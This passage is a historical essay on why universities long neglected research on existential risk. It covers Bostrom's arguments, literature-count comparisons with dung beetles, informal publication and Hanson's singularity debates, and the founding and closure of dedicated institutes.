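He answered the complaint that prediction is not academic enough by noting that universities already accept the philosophy of art and of religion. He agreed that science still needed specialists, and that a philosopher who wrote about the Great Filter would have to learn a lot of biology, including why oxygen built up in the atmosphere when it did. He also warned that his reasoning on that subject would seem "very speculative and flaky", partly because it was speculative and flaky.

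The third reason is the strongest, since philosophers were already debating the doomsday argument in their own journals. Bostrom's later work only partly supports the second. His training helped him define superintelligence and existential risk, but he could not use it to predict which method of machine learning would succeed, and he picked the wrong one. He also did not explain how a university would judge a polymath. A department can ask other specialists in ethics to assess an ethicist's papers, but someone who combines neuroscience, economics and probability theory may have no colleague who can check all of it.

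### Why so few academics joined in

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom gave three reasons for the neglect. Many of the gravest dangers would come from future technologies that people had only recently begun to understand. The subject was unavoidably speculative and spanned several disciplines. Finally, people dislike thinking seriously about something so depressing.

The depressing nature of the subject is a poor explanation for why universities neglected it. Scholars have written at length about genocide, famine and cancer, and Bostrom declined to discuss how to prevent nuclear war because there was already "a vast literature" on it. Novelty explains the neglect of nanotechnology better than the neglect of machine intelligence, because Good had set out his argument about intelligent machines 37 years before Bostrom wrote.

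The speculative nature of the work also cannot fully explain why universities neglected it. Physicists discussed the collapse of the vacuum of space in their best journals, though nobody has ever seen it happen. They could do so because they shared equations for checking each other's calculations. Likewise, a referee for *Mind* could check a paper on the doomsday argument without knowing anything about the risk of war. No comparable method existed for checking a claim about what a superintelligence would do. The mixture of disciplines made this worse, since the few people who could judge one part of such a paper often knew little about the rest.

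Computer scientists had a further reason to avoid the subject. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Good and Moravec also made forecasts that failed, and governments cut the field's funding more than once after disappointing results. A researcher who talked about superhuman machines in the 1990s risked reminding people of these failures. Philosophers had no such record, so failed forecasts explain their silence less well.

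The transhumanists' image probably discouraged universities from taking up their work. The Observer (1995) ran a cover story on Max More's followers, who called themselves Extropians, and described their T-shirts, their special handshake and the new names some had adopted (More was born Max O'Connor). A young philosopher might reasonably have hesitated to list an article in *Extropy* on a job application. There is no direct evidence that anyone rejected a paper because of this image, but it may be why the editors took "Transhumanism" out of their journal's title.

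Some readers thought the work was bad. In a blog post, *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to an article from the journal *Risk Analysis*. One reader found it hard to believe that the article had passed peer review. He complained that its probabilities were not based on data and that it put physics experiments on the same level as alien invasions. One blog comment is very weak evidence of what academics thought. The complaint about data was fair for many of the early estimates, but the complaint about physics was not, because physicists had published a study of whether a collider could destroy the planet.

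The authors may also have contributed to the neglect by not submitting to mainstream journals more often. Bostrom had some success with them in 2003, when *Philosophical Quarterly* published his simulation argument, *Utilitas* published *Astronomical Waste*, and *Futures* ran a symposium on his paper about machine intelligence. The first two papers still fit the older pattern, since a philosopher can assess them without deciding when superintelligence will arrive.

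### Dung flies and dung beetles

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that there was more scholarly work "on the life-habits of the dung fly than on existential risks". He gave no figures for this joking comparison, though biologists have studied the dung fly's mating behaviour intensively since the 1970s.

Bostrom's comparison with the literature on dung flies is fair only for work on human extinction in general. He had only just introduced his definition of existential risks, so hardly anyone could have written about them under that name. But he put nuclear war second on his list of ways humanity could die out, and far more has been written about nuclear war than about dung flies.

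He later switched to beetles and gave numbers. *Endgame Philosophy* cites his 2013 search of Scopus, a database of academic papers, which found 900 on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on "human extinction". In *are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction* (2019), a forum user repeated the exercise with Google Scholar for work since 2018:

| Search | Results |
|---|---|
| Dung beetles | 1,830 |
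| "Human extinction" | 449 |
| The same, or "existential risk", or "global catastrophic risk" | 940 |

The search still found more papers on beetles than on human extinction, but adding two phrases cut the ratio from about four to one to two to one. The counts for 2013 and 2019 come from different databases, so they can't show how fast the study of extinction grew. They also don't measure how much research was needed. A better argument that the subject was neglected is Bostrom's estimate, in a footnote to the 2002 paper, that a million dollars could make a vast difference to the amount of research on existential risks, but would make very little difference if spent on world peace.

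### Fast publication and friendly critics

Informal publication was much quicker. Bostrom wrote *When Machines Outsmart Humans* in 1999 and waited four years for *Futures* to publish it. Hanson's follow-up to Bostrom's simulation argument, an article on how to live in a simulation, came out in September 2001, before the original paper. Bostrom (2001), in *The Simulation Argument*, told a mailing list that December that he had just finished that paper, and *Philosophical Quarterly* printed it in 2003. The web also let anyone read the work for free and let authors correct their mistakes.

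Hanson also tried to get serious criticism online. For his 1998 debate on Vinge's idea of a singularity, he invited 34 people to write comments, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economist Hal Varian. Hanson (1998) limited comments to 1,500 words in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*. Thirteen people responded, and Vinge replied to them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians' mailing list. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explained that conversations on the subject usually ranged too widely for anyone to examine one claim properly.

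Halfway through the debate, Hanson complained that many people preferred to discuss their own idea of a singularity instead of Vinge's. He said he would be content with a consensus that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. The debate did help clarify Vinge's position. Vinge had claimed that events after the singularity would be unknowable, but Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, reported that Vinge now seemed to mean only that they would be "qualitatively less understandable". This much weaker claim leaves room for forecasts such as Hanson's own. Ten years later, Hanson used a similar format to debate Yudkowsky, in a long series of blog posts, about how quickly an AI could improve itself.

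In a journal, an opponent has to state an objection precisely and the author has to answer it. Korb and Oliver raised objections in *Mind* that Bostrom had to answer, and readers could see which of their points failed. *Existential Risks* received no comparable reply when it came out. A hostile referee might have pressed Bostrom on the examples that do not fit his four classes. Cremer, Kemp and Greaves published their objections to the definition about two decades later.

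Referees at good journals also miss errors. Bostrom's 1999 paper in *Mind*, for example, has an arithmetic slip in the expected number of humans. Work in the informal venues suffered less from weak refereeing than from a lack of opponents willing to publish detailed criticism.

### Institutes of their own

Bostrom never persuaded philosophy departments to make prediction part of their subject, but in 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists worked together on these questions. Martin Rees and others founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. The Oxford institute closed in April 2024. According to its closing statement, the philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring or raising money since 2020 and then decided not to renew the remaining contracts.

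By 2026 the study of existential risk still had few dedicated university posts, but philosophers and economists no longer had to publish in transhumanist magazines to debate it. Thorstad published his two papers disputing the value of preventing extinction in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and *Ethics*, which are among the most selective journals in moral philosophy. Bostrom's old journal has changed its name again, to the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, and its editors still invite papers on subjects too speculative for other journals.
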